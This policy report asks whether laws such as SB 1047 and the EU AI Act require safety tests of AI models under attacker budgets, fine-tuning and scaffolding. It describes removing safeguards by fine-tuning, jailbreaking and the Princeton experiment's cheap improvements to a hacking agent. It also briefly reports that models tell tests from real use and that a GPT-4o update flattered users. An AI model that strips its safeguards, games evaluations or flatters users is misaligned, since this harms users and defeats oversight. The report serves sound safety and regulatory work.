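# Could regulators require compute-aware safety evaluations of AI models?

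## Why a model's risk can grow after it has been tested

A compute-aware safety evaluation measures how much harm an AI model could help an attacker do with different amounts of computing power. Static evaluations, which are more common, test the model only in the configuration its developer releases and usually produce a single score. After release, other people retrain the model, attach tools to it or let it work for longer, and any of these changes can make it good at a dangerous task that it failed in the developer's test.

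Most of the models this report covers are large language models, which read and write text in tokens (words or pieces of words). Training sets a model's weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that store what it has learned. The weights then stay the same unless someone changes them. Before release, the developer or an outside tester gives the model tasks that stand in for a real danger, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and counts the successes. Testers may also check whether the model refuses harmful requests.

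### What a static evaluation leaves out

A static evaluation measures how often a model succeeds at a set of tasks with a fixed prompt, set of tools and token budget. Fixing these conditions makes the test cheap to run, lets other people repeat it, and allows a fair comparison between models. But a low score may mean either that the model lacks the skill or only that the run stopped too early. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compare a test with one tight budget to examining a human expert under severe time pressure. They work at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. If the success rate is still rising when the test ends, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. For example, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model the institute tried could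 finish one simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, on a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

Testers know about this problem and try to get round it through elicitation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), defines elicitation as unlocking or enhancing a model's abilities after training to measure them at the level the test requires, which may be below the model's maximum. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists mostly simple techniques, such as prompts that encourage planning, access to a command line or the internet, generating several answers and keeping the best, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. AISI cites research estimating that such techniques improve a model about as much as using five to twenty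 times more computing power in training.

Every item on that list is open to an attacker too. The tester, though, usually leaves the weights alone and stops when the money or the schedule runs out, and an attacker has no reason to respect the tester's limits. The gap may also be getting wider. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote the second International AI Safety Report, found that improvements in capability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. If so, a good part of what a model will eventually do depends on work that other people can carry on after the release. (The same report describes a separate weakness of testing before release, that models now more often tell a test from real use. Raising the attacker's budget in the test does nothing about that.)

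### How others can change a model

The best-known change is fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new data or rewards. Companies use it to adapt a general model to their own work, but an attacker can use it to remove a model's refusals or add a harmful skill. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have fine-tuned thousands of text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They think enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most make the safeguards laborious to remove, which researchers call tamper resistance. Fine-tuning for an innocent purpose can also bring out harmful behaviour.

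Fine-tuning is one form of tampering, which means any direct change to a model's weights or internal states. Pruning deletes some of the weights, and merging combines the weights of several models into one. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision so that the model can run on cheaper hardware. Steering changes the model's internal states while it is running. Casper and colleagues also count distillation, which is training a second model to imitate the first. They point out that research on tamper resistance has concentrated on fine-tuning, so much less is known about what a determined attacker could do with the other methods.

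Other changes can increase risk without altering the model's weights. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a working procedure, such as how to break a job into steps and what to do when a command fails. A better scaffold can turn a chatbot that describes an attack into an agent that carries one out. An attacker can also rewrite the instructions after each failure, or have the model do it.

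The simplest change someone can make after a model has been tested is to spend more on running it. The money can pay for one long run, in which the model explores and corrects its mistakes, or for many separate attempts, of which only one has to succeed. In long runs, agents can get stuck repeating the same command or reach the limit on how much text they can process at once. Separate attempts help only if the target allows them. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes stateful environments, such as a login page that locks the account after several failures, from non-stateful ones, such as a program file on the attacker's own machine that can be attacked afresh many times.

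The same authors, most of them at Princeton University, distinguish two kinds of compute that anyone setting an attacker's compute budget has to consider. Adaptation-time compute improves the agent before any attack, through fine-tuning or a better scaffold, and its benefits can carry over to many targets. Deployment-time compute goes into a particular attack, and the attacker has to spend it again for the next one. A modification that takes a lot of compute may therefore require little per victim when it is used in many attacks.

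### Open-weight models and served models

How many of these changes an outsider can make depends on how the developer releases the model. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. With a served model, the weights stay on the provider's computers, and customers send requests through a website or a programming interface (API).

A provider that serves a model can screen inputs and outputs, check who its customers are, watch for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. A developer who releases weights loses nearly all of this control. The developer can include filters, but anyone who runs the model can switch them off, and released copies cannot be recalled. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI returned its served model GPT-4o to an earlier version after outside evaluation found that an update flattered users excessively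 and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month when they wrote.

When a provider keeps a model's weights private, customers can't prune, merge or otherwise edit them directly, but the model can still change. Some providers sell fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer uploads examples, the provider trains a modified version of the model, and the customer uses it through the API. Casper and colleagues note that several of the demonstrations that fine-tuning can remove safeguards used such services. Providers still have no reliable way to detect harmful training data that a customer has disguised. Customers can also build any scaffold they like around the API on their own machines.

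Attackers can also try repeatedly. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) reported that sophisticated attackers got past models' safeguards around half the time when they had ten attempts. A provider that notices can close the account or tighten the filter, so attackers may get less out of a served model over time. Nobody can do this for an open-weight model.

### Counting an attacker's effort

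To say that risk rises with effort, a tester needs a unit of effort. The most basic is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, meaning a single addition or multiplication of the kind that makes up nearly all of a model's work. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, use a standard approximation for the cost of running a language model:

FLOP ≈ 2 × number of parameters × number of tokens

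A model with 8 billion parameters that processes 250 tokens uses about 2 × 8 billion × 250, or 4 trillion, FLOP. Ten attempts of that length use 40 trillion. Ehghaghi and colleagues prefer this measure because it doesn't depend on which chip is used.

Attackers, however, rent chips. A GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour, so eight GPU-hours can be one chip for eight hours or eight chips for one. In *The “Bubble” of Risk*, a post on a Princeton blog, Wei prices eight hours on Nvidia's H100 chip at about $36, or $4.50 an hour. The number of FLOP in a GPU-hour depends on the chip and on how well the software uses it. At a steady 400 trillion FLOP a second (a round number for illustration), an hour would cover 360,000 of the 250-token runs above. Inefficient software might complete only a small fraction of that on the same chip.

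The results need a measure as well, since an attacker who can retry cares about succeeding once. That measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Testers estimate it by running the task n times, counting the c successes and working out how often a random choice of k runs would contain at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Suppose a model solves a task in 3 runs out of 12, so its pass@1 is 25%. For k = 5, there are 792 ways to choose five runs, and 126 of them contain only failures. The same model, unchanged, therefore has a pass@5 of 1 − 126/792, or about 84%. The formula assumes that the attempts are interchangeable, but an attacker who learns from each failure breaks that assumption and usually does better than the formula predicts.

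With a unit of effort and a measure of success, a tester can draw what Ehghaghi and colleagues call a risk-compute curve, which plots attack success against the average computing power spent. The idea comes from computer security, where engineers have long rated a lock or a cipher by its "work factor", the effort needed to break it. Suppose one model writes a defamatory article at the first request and another only at the tenth. A test that allows ten requests scores both as complete failures, but the curve shows that the second took more computing power to break. The curves Ehghaghi and colleagues drew cover only attacks through prompts on models with unchanged weights, and an owner of the weights could try other attacks as well.

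### The risk envelope

The curve describes one method of attack. The risk envelope is the whole range of harmful capability that a model can reach under a stated set of modifications and a stated attacker budget. Its outer edge depends on three choices and can be written as a function:

R(A, B, t) = the highest success rate that any method in the set A, available at date t and costing no more than B, can achieve

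A static evaluation measures one point inside this range. Allowing more kinds of modification or a bigger budget can move the edge outwards but never inwards, because all the earlier methods remain available. The edge also depends on the date, which is easier to overlook. AISI observes that as the cost per token falls, more people can afford capabilities that were once prohibitively expensive, and better scaffolds and training methods also appear after a release. The envelope of an open-weight model can therefore grow even if its weights don't change. A tester can try only some of the methods in A, so the measured edge is at best a lower estimate of the real one.

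The idea comes from the Princeton group. Wei describes a "bubble" of risk around each model, whose size depends on how much freedom an adversary has to improve an agent built on it. In the group's experiment, less than $36 worth of computing markedly improved a hacking agent. The experiment covered only cybersecurity, which the group chose partly because attackers can easily tell whether a break-in has worked and successful ones are profitable. The group also barred the imagined attacker from outside help, such as a stronger model, so that any improvement could be attributed to the model being tested. This restriction is relevant to marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible.

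Wei concludes that compute-aware testing "may be required for actual regulatory compliance", and he gives two reasons. First, it matters in American negligence law whether a harm was foreseeable, and a bubble shows how easily someone could make a harmful modification. Second, California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have extended a developer's duties to some fine-tuned versions of its model. Neither is a rule that prescribes such a test, and the "may" in his claim is an important qualification.

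Supporters of making the suggestion a legal duty argue that a regulator who sees only static scores is approving a model in a form that few attackers will use. Opponents answer that the range of possible attacks and modifications has no natural limit, so a duty to measure it would cost a great deal and settle little. The two sides disagree about which attackers and modifications a test should count and in what units, how much a well-funded attacker could add to a model, whether safeguards built into the weights can guarantee a minimum cost of attack, and whether anyone could enforce the duty.

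## What laws and codes already ask of developers

In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to test for what other people could do to their models after release, but the governor vetoed it. A European Union law now in force requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them. Under the EU's voluntary code, written to help companies comply, testers should be able to get as much out of a model as a realistic attacker could. The California bill and the EU framework both come close to requiring developers to measure the risk envelope, but neither sets an attacker's budget for the tests or requires developers to show how the risk changes as that budget grows.

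### California's vetoed bill

California's 2024 bill SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required developers of "covered models" to guard against "critical harm". Until 2027, covered models would have been those trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

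The legislators knew that a covered model would not stay as its developer left it, so they extended many of the duties to a "covered model derivative". Four kinds of copy fell under that name:

- an unmodified copy of a covered model;
- a copy with post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning;
- a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million;
- a copy combined with other software, which would take in most scaffolds.

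Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and become a developer with their own duties. A company that spent $20 million on 2 × 10^25 operations would have been below the compute threshold, so the original developer would still have been responsible for the derivative. If the company had instead spent $50 million on 4 × 10^25 operations, it would have been responsible for the new model.

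Read literally, the cost condition in the third item excludes any copy that someone fine-tuned for less than $10 million, and nearly all malicious fine-tuning would cost far less than that. The law firm Foley, in its summary of the amended bill, gave no cost condition and counted every copy fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations. The firm may have worked from a different version or taken the condition for a mistake. Its reading fits the purpose of the definition better, but the text sent to the governor includes the condition. A lawyer could have argued that the fourth item covers a cheaply retrained copy because an attacker would combine it with other software, but it is unclear whether a court would have agreed.

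The testing duties covered more than derivatives. Before training a covered model, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol that included a testing procedure. In that procedure, the developer had to take reasonable care to find out whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer also had to explain in detail how the tests assessed the risks of "post-training modifications". The California Legislature defined these as changes to a model's capabilities by any means, including fine-tuning, access to tools or data, the removal of safeguards and combination with other software. This definition has no minimum cost. A $36 fine-tuning run like the one in Wei's experiment may not have produced a "derivative", but it was plainly a "post-training modification", and a developer whose tests ignored such runs would have had trouble explaining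 how the tests assessed the risk.

Developers also had to describe how their tests addressed the risk that someone would use the model to modify a model or create another covered one. Before release, they had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing critical harm, and keep detailed enough records of the tests for a third party to replicate them. They could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause such harm. Every year they had to review the protocol and re-evaluate their procedures and safeguards, which would have partly addressed the growth of the envelope.

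The bill's duties to be able to shut a model down and to report safety incidents covered only the derivatives that the developer controlled. Its duties to test derivatives and to take reasonable care that they caused no critical harm had no such limit. A company that published a model's weights would therefore not have had to shut down copies on other people's machines, which it couldn't have done, but it would still have had to consider beforehand what those people might turn the copies into.

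The bill was much less definite about the attacker's resources. It described an attacker only in its cybersecurity clause, which required protection against misuse and unsafe modification by, among others, "advanced persistent threats", meaning adversaries with sophisticated expertise and significant resources. That clause dealt with keeping attackers away from the model and the derivatives under the developer's control. The testing clauses did not specify whether a tester should imitate a student with a rented chip or a government laboratory. They also did not address longer runs. An attacker who buys more running time for an unchanged copy has arguably modified nothing. The copy would still have counted as a derivative, so the developer would have had to test it, but could have done so at any token budget.

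The legislators wrote a version of marginal risk into the bill. Its definition of critical harm excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from other public sources. It also excluded harm from a model combined with other software, if the model had not materially contributed to what that software could do.

The Assembly passed the bill on August 28, 2024, and the Senate passed it a day later. Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) vetoed it on September 29. His veto message is mostly about which models the bill covered. He thought a threshold based on cost and computing power could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones or more so. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or used sensitive data. He did not mention derivatives, fine-tuning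 or testing modified models.

The veto is weak evidence about how California's government would receive a requirement for compute-aware evaluations. Newsom rejected using computing power to decide which models to regulate, whereas these evaluations would use it to measure what an attacker could get a model to do. He asked for rules informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and a risk-compute curve could be a small part of such an analysis, though he gave no sign of having that in mind.

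### The duty in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act also sets a training-compute threshold, at a tenth of California's. It classifies a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as a model "with systemic risk" unless the provider persuades the European Commission that the model is an exception. (The provider is the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market.) The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Systemic risks are risks specific to the most capable models that have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to, for example, public health, security or fundamental rights.

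According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, and to conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers act as attackers. Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, marketing or use. These duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the Commission set August 2, 2026 as the date it would start enforcing them with fines. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation requirements, unless the model has systemic risk.

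That summary does not mention fine-tuning, scaffolds or an attacker's budget. A provider might test a model only with prompts, leaving the weights unchanged and the safeguards in place, and still accurately call this adversarial testing. Whether that would be enough depends on what counts as the state of the art, which changes over time and which a regulator and a company may see differently.

Two interpretations in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) favour a wider test. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. First, providers must assess risk continuously while a model is in development, on the market or in use, so a single test before release isn't enough. Second, a provider can't use safeguards, such as the model's refusal of dangerous requests, to argue that the model should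 not count as having systemic risk, because the Commission considers that safeguards manage the risk without removing it. That is close to the reasoning behind tests on modified models, though here the Commission applies it only to the question of which models the rules cover.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The European Commission publishes the detail in a Code of Practice with three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Independent experts wrote the safety and security chapter. In a statement on a website of the non-profit Future of Life Institute, their chairs and vice-chairs describe the Code as a voluntary tool that offers one way of complying with the Act. A company that does not sign must show the Commission that its own way is adequate. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety and security chapter the clearest statement to date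 of how the EU expects leading developers to test and secure their models, and thought it might shape expectations elsewhere.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) takes computing power into account. In one of the opening recitals, signatories recognise that their assessments should include, "as reasonably foreseeable", the software into which others may build the model and the computing resources available at inference time, when the model is running. A recital only guides interpretation, but the commitments also refer to compute. Between full assessments, signatories run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, and the suggested triggers include amounts of training compute and of inference compute. Signatories must also update their report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, if a change materially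 undermines their case that the risks are acceptable. Examples of such changes include further training, additional tools and an increase in inference compute.

The most relevant passage is in the appendix on model evaluations, which requires signatories to use elicitation techniques that are at least state of the art and that minimise the risk of underestimating the model's capabilities. The drafters suggest varying the test-time compute, rate limits, scaffolding and tools, as well as fine-tuning the model and engineering its prompts. At a minimum, testers must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". They must also match the expected conditions of use, such as the tools that customers are likely to attach.

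A signatory first identifies the risks, which must include weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm might come about. If one scenario has a criminal gang using the model to break into hospital networks, the testers must be able to get as much out of the model as that gang could. If the company plans to publish the weights, the gang could fine-tune them, so testing without fine-tuning would fall short of the minimum. If the company plans to keep the weights on its own servers and offers no fine-tuning service, prompts and a good scaffold may be enough.

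At least in some cases, this requires signatories to test under modification, and it ties the test to what the attacker can do, whereas a static evaluation reflects only the tester's convenience. Its weakness is that the company writes the scenarios. The chapter requires them to be "appropriate" in number and detail, but it doesn't list attackers they must include or set a minimum budget for those attackers. A company that imagined only amateurs could test at an amateur's level. One well-chosen attacker would also be enough for a given scenario. The signatory would then measure a single point in the envelope, perhaps a much better one than a static evaluation reaches, without learning whether ten times the budget would have made the model far more dangerous.

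The drafting leaves some doubt about whether signatories must test against fine-tuning, which appears only as an example. A signatory whose case for release depends on its safeguards must test them "under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". Jailbreaking means using prompts to get round a model's refusals. In the chapter's glossary, "including" introduces a minimum that signatories have to meet, but "e.g." and "such as" have no such definition. On a narrow reading, a company could test jailbreaks and leave fine-tuning out. But signatories also agree to interpret every commitment in the light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk, so the narrow reading would be hard to defend for an open-weight model.

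Samwald and colleagues also deal with removed safeguards more directly than the California bill did. Their list of possible sources of risk includes a model's "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails". Testers should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safety measures, such as a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse requests, if one exists. In its report to the AI Office, the company must compare the risk with safeguards in place against the risk when the model is fully elicited. A helpful-only version is a convenient stand-in for a model whose refusals an attacker has removed. Testing it doesn't show how much removing them would cost, or what the attacker could add by training the model on new material.

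There are no separate tests for open-weight models. The drafters rely on general clauses, chiefly one that requires safeguards robust enough for the company's "release and distribution strategy". They suggest that a company might hold back the weights at first and release them later. Other provisions suit open weights poorly. If risks prove unacceptable, a signatory is supposed to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, but nobody can recall published weights. The duty to protect weights from theft reasonably ends once the company has published them. These provisions therefore depend almost entirely on what the company learns before publication, so the quality of elicitation matters even more for open models.

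The chapter's glossary does specify a budget for one kind of attacker. It defines "non-state external threats" as groups roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. The commitment on security uses this definition to help companies decide which thieves they should be able to keep out. The tests for misuse don't use it, which is odd, because a group that could afford to steal a model could presumably also afford to modify it. Still, the definition shows that regulators and experts were able to agree on a description of an attacker, including a budget, for one part of the document.

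Elsewhere, the code deals with the attacker's unknown resources by requiring a safety margin. A signatory defines "tiers" of risk, mostly by what the model can do. When it judges whether the risk is acceptable, it must allow for weak elicitation, capability improvements after the test and the chance that someone gets round the safeguards. These are three of the reasons a static score understates the risk. The company has to estimate the size of the margin, and testing the model at several compute budgets would be one way to support that estimate.

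Signatories can also avoid some of the work. For instance, a signatory can skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the process. It must show this by comparing the models' scores on light-weight benchmarks, which are short standard tests. It must also know of no difference between the models, in their safeguards or anything else, that could foreseeably increase the risk. A company that knew its new model was easier to retrain would fail this second condition, but one that had never checked could rely on the benchmark scores.

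### When someone else changes the model

The Code binds the company that developed the model. The AI Act can also apply to a downstream modifier, a person or company that changes someone else's model, but its text does not specify when a modifier becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the computing power used to train the original as an indication of such a difference.

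Modifiers often can't find out how much compute was used to train the original model. If they can't estimate it either, the Commission sets the cutoff for the modification's compute at a third of the relevant legal threshold. This is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. A modifier who exceeds the cutoff with a systemic-risk model takes on all the duties for such models, including evaluation and notice to the Commission. For other general-purpose models, the duties cover only the modification and the data used for it.

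The Commission chose a relative threshold because the compute needed for a given modification rises with the number of parameters in the model. A fixed figure would have caught modest changes to large models and missed thorough changes to small ones. SB 1047 used a fixed figure of 3 × 10^25 operations. For a model just over the bill's own threshold, that is 30% of the original training compute, close to the Commission's proportion.

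Both thresholds are far above the compute an attacker is likely to use. At the previous section's round figure of 400 trillion operations a second, one chip performs about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP in eight hours. The Commission's fallback threshold for systemic-risk models is nearly 300,000 times as high. Retraining a very large model would take more compute than that eight-hour run, but could still stay far below the threshold. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and calls it "primarily forward-looking". The criterion counts training compute, so someone who builds a better scaffold or pays for longer runs would not come near it.

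This makes sense as a way to spare ordinary businesses that adapt a model to their own needs, which is the European Commission's stated aim. It works poorly as a way to identify dangerous modifications, because they can be as cheap as the one in the Princeton experiment. An attacker is also very unlikely to register as a provider. The original developer would therefore have to do any testing for cheap malicious changes under the EU's rules.

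The Commission's reasoning indirectly supports that conclusion. The Commission justifies the modifier's duties partly by saying that the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how a modification of this size would change the systemic risk. This implies that some smaller modifications are foreseeable and so belong in the original provider's assessment, although the Commission does not say so explicitly in the guidelines.

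Fine-tuning services may be a clearer case. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's API, the European Commission decides case by case whether the customer or the provider has modified it, and considers control of the weights an important factor. In most such services, the provider keeps the weights. If the provider counts as the modifier, the new version is part of the same model's lifecycle, and the provider must keep assessing its risks.

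### California after the veto

California returned to the subject in 2025 with SB 53, a law based on disclosure. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, it applies in full to developers that use an extraordinarily high amount of computing power and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they manage catastrophic risks, and a transparency report for each model they release. The law defines a risk as catastrophic if it would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

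According to the analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures" and requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage such risks. On that description, a developer that tests only the released configuration can comply by saying so. Readers of the report can then see that the developer has not tested modified versions, which may embarrass the company or prompt questions from insurers or customers. The vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have required much more. The developer would have had to explain how its tests assessed the risks of modification, and it could not have given a satisfactory answer without such tests.

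### Negligence and foreseeable modifications

American developers are also subject to negligence law, which courts have developed case by case and which applies even without a statute about AI. A person can sue someone who owed them a duty of care and harmed them by failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. Wei's argument from foreseeability is based on this law.

Foreseeability comes in at more than one stage. It helps to decide whether the defendant was careless at all, since nobody has to guard against dangers that a reasonable person would not have anticipated. The best-known statement of how to weigh a precaution is from Judge Learned Hand, in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A defendant is negligent for leaving out a precaution if

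B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it and L the size of the loss. Courts rarely put numbers into the formula, but it shows how the argument would go. Suppose that a set of fine-tuning tests costs $100,000, and that the harm in question is a cyberattack with $500 million of damage, the figure in SB 1047. The tests would then be worth their cost if they reduced the chance of the attack by more than 1 in 5,000. (Strictly, P should be the part of the probability that the precaution would remove.)

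The other stage concerns the link between the carelessness and the harm. When AI is misused, the direct cause of the harm is nearly always a criminal, and courts are often reluctant to hold one person liable for another's deliberate crime. They are less reluctant when the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A landlord who ignores a broken lock after a series of burglaries can't easily blame the next burglar alone. A developer who releases a model knowing that people routinely strip the safeguards from such models is in a somewhat similar position.

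A cheap, well-known modification is therefore the easiest to call foreseeable. If the method is in published papers, the developer either knew of it or should have known, and negligence law usually treats the two alike. If it costs $36, many people can afford it, which raises P. A modification that requires an unpublished technique and $10 million of computing is harder to anticipate and available to far fewer people, so a court would be slower to blame a developer for missing it. The Commission's remark about what a provider "cannot reasonably foresee" supports this reasoning, although its guidelines apply only to the AI Act, not to liability.

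It is uncertain whether negligence law already requires compute-aware tests, and it will stay uncertain until a court rules, which happens only after someone has been hurt. Because a test alone doesn't prevent an attack, the injured person would also have to show that a careful developer, on seeing the results, would have withheld or changed the model, and that this would have stopped the attack. The claim might fail on that last point if the attacker could have done the same with another company's model. Marginal risk matters to regulators for much the same reason.

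Liability can even discourage testing. A developer that has measured how little it costs to make its model dangerous has created evidence that a plaintiff could use against it. A developer can't plead ignorance if a reasonable developer would have run the test, but what counts as reasonable depends partly on what other developers do. SB 1047 would have made this comparison explicit by letting courts consider whether a developer's safety protocol was inferior, comparable or superior to those of companies with similarly powerful models. As long as few companies test across a range of attacker budgets, a company that doesn't can cite industry practice in its defence.

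| Rule | Status | Must developers test modified versions? | Does it name an attacker's budget for those tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in September 2024 | Yes. Testing procedures had to cover derivatives and post-training modifications | No |
| AI Act, Article 55 (EU) | In force, with fines from August 2026 | Not expressly. Providers must carry out adversarial testing | No |
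| Code of Practice, safety and security chapter (EU) | Voluntary | Yes, where the attackers in the company's own scenarios could modify the model. Fine-tuning is an example of how | No. The €1 million figure concerns theft of the model |
| Commission guidelines on modifiers (EU) | Not binding | Only a modifier that uses more than a third of the original training compute takes on a provider's duties | No. The threshold measures the modifier's training compute |
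| SB 53 (California) | Enacted in 2025 | No particular test, according to the California State Assembly. Developers explain whether and how they assess risks | No |
| Negligence law (United States) | Made by courts, case by case | Only if a reasonable developer would have done so | No |

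## The case for requiring tests across attacker budgets

None of these rules specifies how much money a tester should assume an attacker will spend. Supporters of compute-aware testing argue that even a small sum can change the result. Their main evidence is the Princeton experiment, in which Wei and colleagues improved a hacking agent with about $36 of computing.

### What $36 bought

The agent ran on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. Researchers at New York University had written its scaffold for capture-the-flag (CTF) contests, in which players crack a program or decipher a file to find a hidden piece of text, the "flag". The agent reads the task, then repeatedly issues a command and reads the result, for up to 20 steps by default.

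The challenges came from InterCode CTF, a collection of 100 from a contest for high-school students. The group removed ten faulty ones, set 54 aside for practice and kept 36 for the test. They then took the role of the attacker and tried five ways of improving the agent, with eight GPU-hours and no outside help.

| Method | What the attacker does | What eight GPU-hours allowed | Works if the target can't be reset? |
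|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | Runs the same agent again from the start | Up to 33 attempts of 20 steps | No |
| More steps | Lets each attempt go on for longer | Up to 5 attempts of 50 steps | Yes, in a single attempt |
| Prompt refinement | Has the model rewrite its instructions after each failure | Up to 15 attempts | No |
| Self-training | Fine-tunes the model on its own successful practice runs | One round of training, then up to 3 attempts | Yes, as preparation |
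| Workflow refinement | Has the model redesign its own scaffold, using practice scores | A few redesigns, then up to 3 attempts | Yes, as preparation |

On a single attempt, the unmodified agent solved 58% of the test challenges, or about 21 of 36. The best method raised the success rate by more than 40% in relative terms, to over 81%, or at least 29 challenges. The budget had to cover the whole test set, so the attacker spent about a dollar per challenge.

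The two success rates measure slightly different things. The 58% is the success rate for a single attempt (pass@1), whereas the higher figure counts a challenge as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. Part of the gain therefore comes from retrying, and a developer who already gives a model many attempts would have measured some of it. Wei and colleagues note that Anthropic allowed 30 attempts in its tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI allowed 12 for o3 and o4-mini. But the testers in the seven earlier evaluations they compared never refined the prompt after failures, retrained the model or redesigned the scaffold. Comparing one attempt with many is also fair when the attacker can retry freely.

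### Why some methods helped more than others

Prompt refinement produced the largest gain. After each failure, the model read the record of the attempt and its earlier notes, then wrote down one thing to stop doing and up to three things to try. The next attempt started with those notes added to the task. Plain repetition carries nothing over, so a new attempt could easily repeat the same failed approach. The notes steered the agent toward a different one and required only one extra model call per attempt. The agent solved more challenges in 15 attempts with notes than in 33 without them, so a pass@k score based on plain repetition would have missed part of the risk.

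Self-training gave a more surprising result. The group ran the agent once through the 54 practice challenges, kept the 33 successful runs and fine-tuned the model on them for five passes. The retrained model then beat the original on the test challenges, whether it had one attempt or several. The training added no outside information about hacking, so presumably the model learned to do reliably what it had previously done only some of the time. Ten passes helped less, because the model's attempts became so alike that repeating them added little. The practice and test challenges came from the same contest, though, so the gain may not carry over to other kinds of hacking.

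If the target can't be reset, the attacker loses the most effective methods. Wei and colleagues assumed a single attempt in this case and scored it by pass@1 alone. The attacker can still allow more steps, but the gains stopped at 40 steps, which took about 2.5 GPU-hours ($11). Any further improvement has to come from preparation, such as scouting the target, building a copy and training on it. Preparation used most of the budget (self-training alone took 7.1 of the eight hours) and brought smaller gains than retrying did against resettable targets. The group therefore wants resettable and non-resettable targets assessed separately.

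### How far a test should go

At a minimum, Wei and colleagues want testers to state how many attempts and steps they allowed, raise both until the score levels off, and show that it has. They don't insist that every tester try all five methods.

Levelling off is harder to define than it sounds. The group cites earlier research in which success after k attempts often follows a curve of roughly this form:

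success ≈ exp(−a × k^(−b))

Here a and b are positive numbers fitted to the data. If the curve starts at 58% and b is 0.5 (a value chosen only for illustration), success reaches 76% after 4 attempts, 87% after 16 and 93% after 64. Each fourfold increase in attempts adds less than the one before, but the curve never becomes completely flat, so a rule would have to specify how small the gains must be before the curve counts as flat.

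McFadyen and colleagues call a curve level if, over the last doubling of the budget, it rises at a rate of less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. That standard is strict when applied to attempts. The curve in the example would still be rising by almost nine points per tenfold increase at 64 attempts, and would not count as level until after 5,000 attempts.

### Whether the result holds for newer models

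The Princeton experiment was small. It used a single mid-sized model that newer models have long surpassed, and each of the 36 challenges accounts for almost three percentage points of the score. The group's confidence intervals account for random variation between runs but not for the choice of challenges. More attempts and more steps also helped on two harder sets of challenges, but the $36 comparison covers only the high-school set.

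Contests of this kind are also very different from a defended company network. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) cites the Princeton result as evidence that static audits underestimate risk, but it argues that testing should move beyond such contests. It notes that leading models already solve more than 80% of Cybench, one of the harder sets, and proposes practice networks in which AI defenders respond during the attack.

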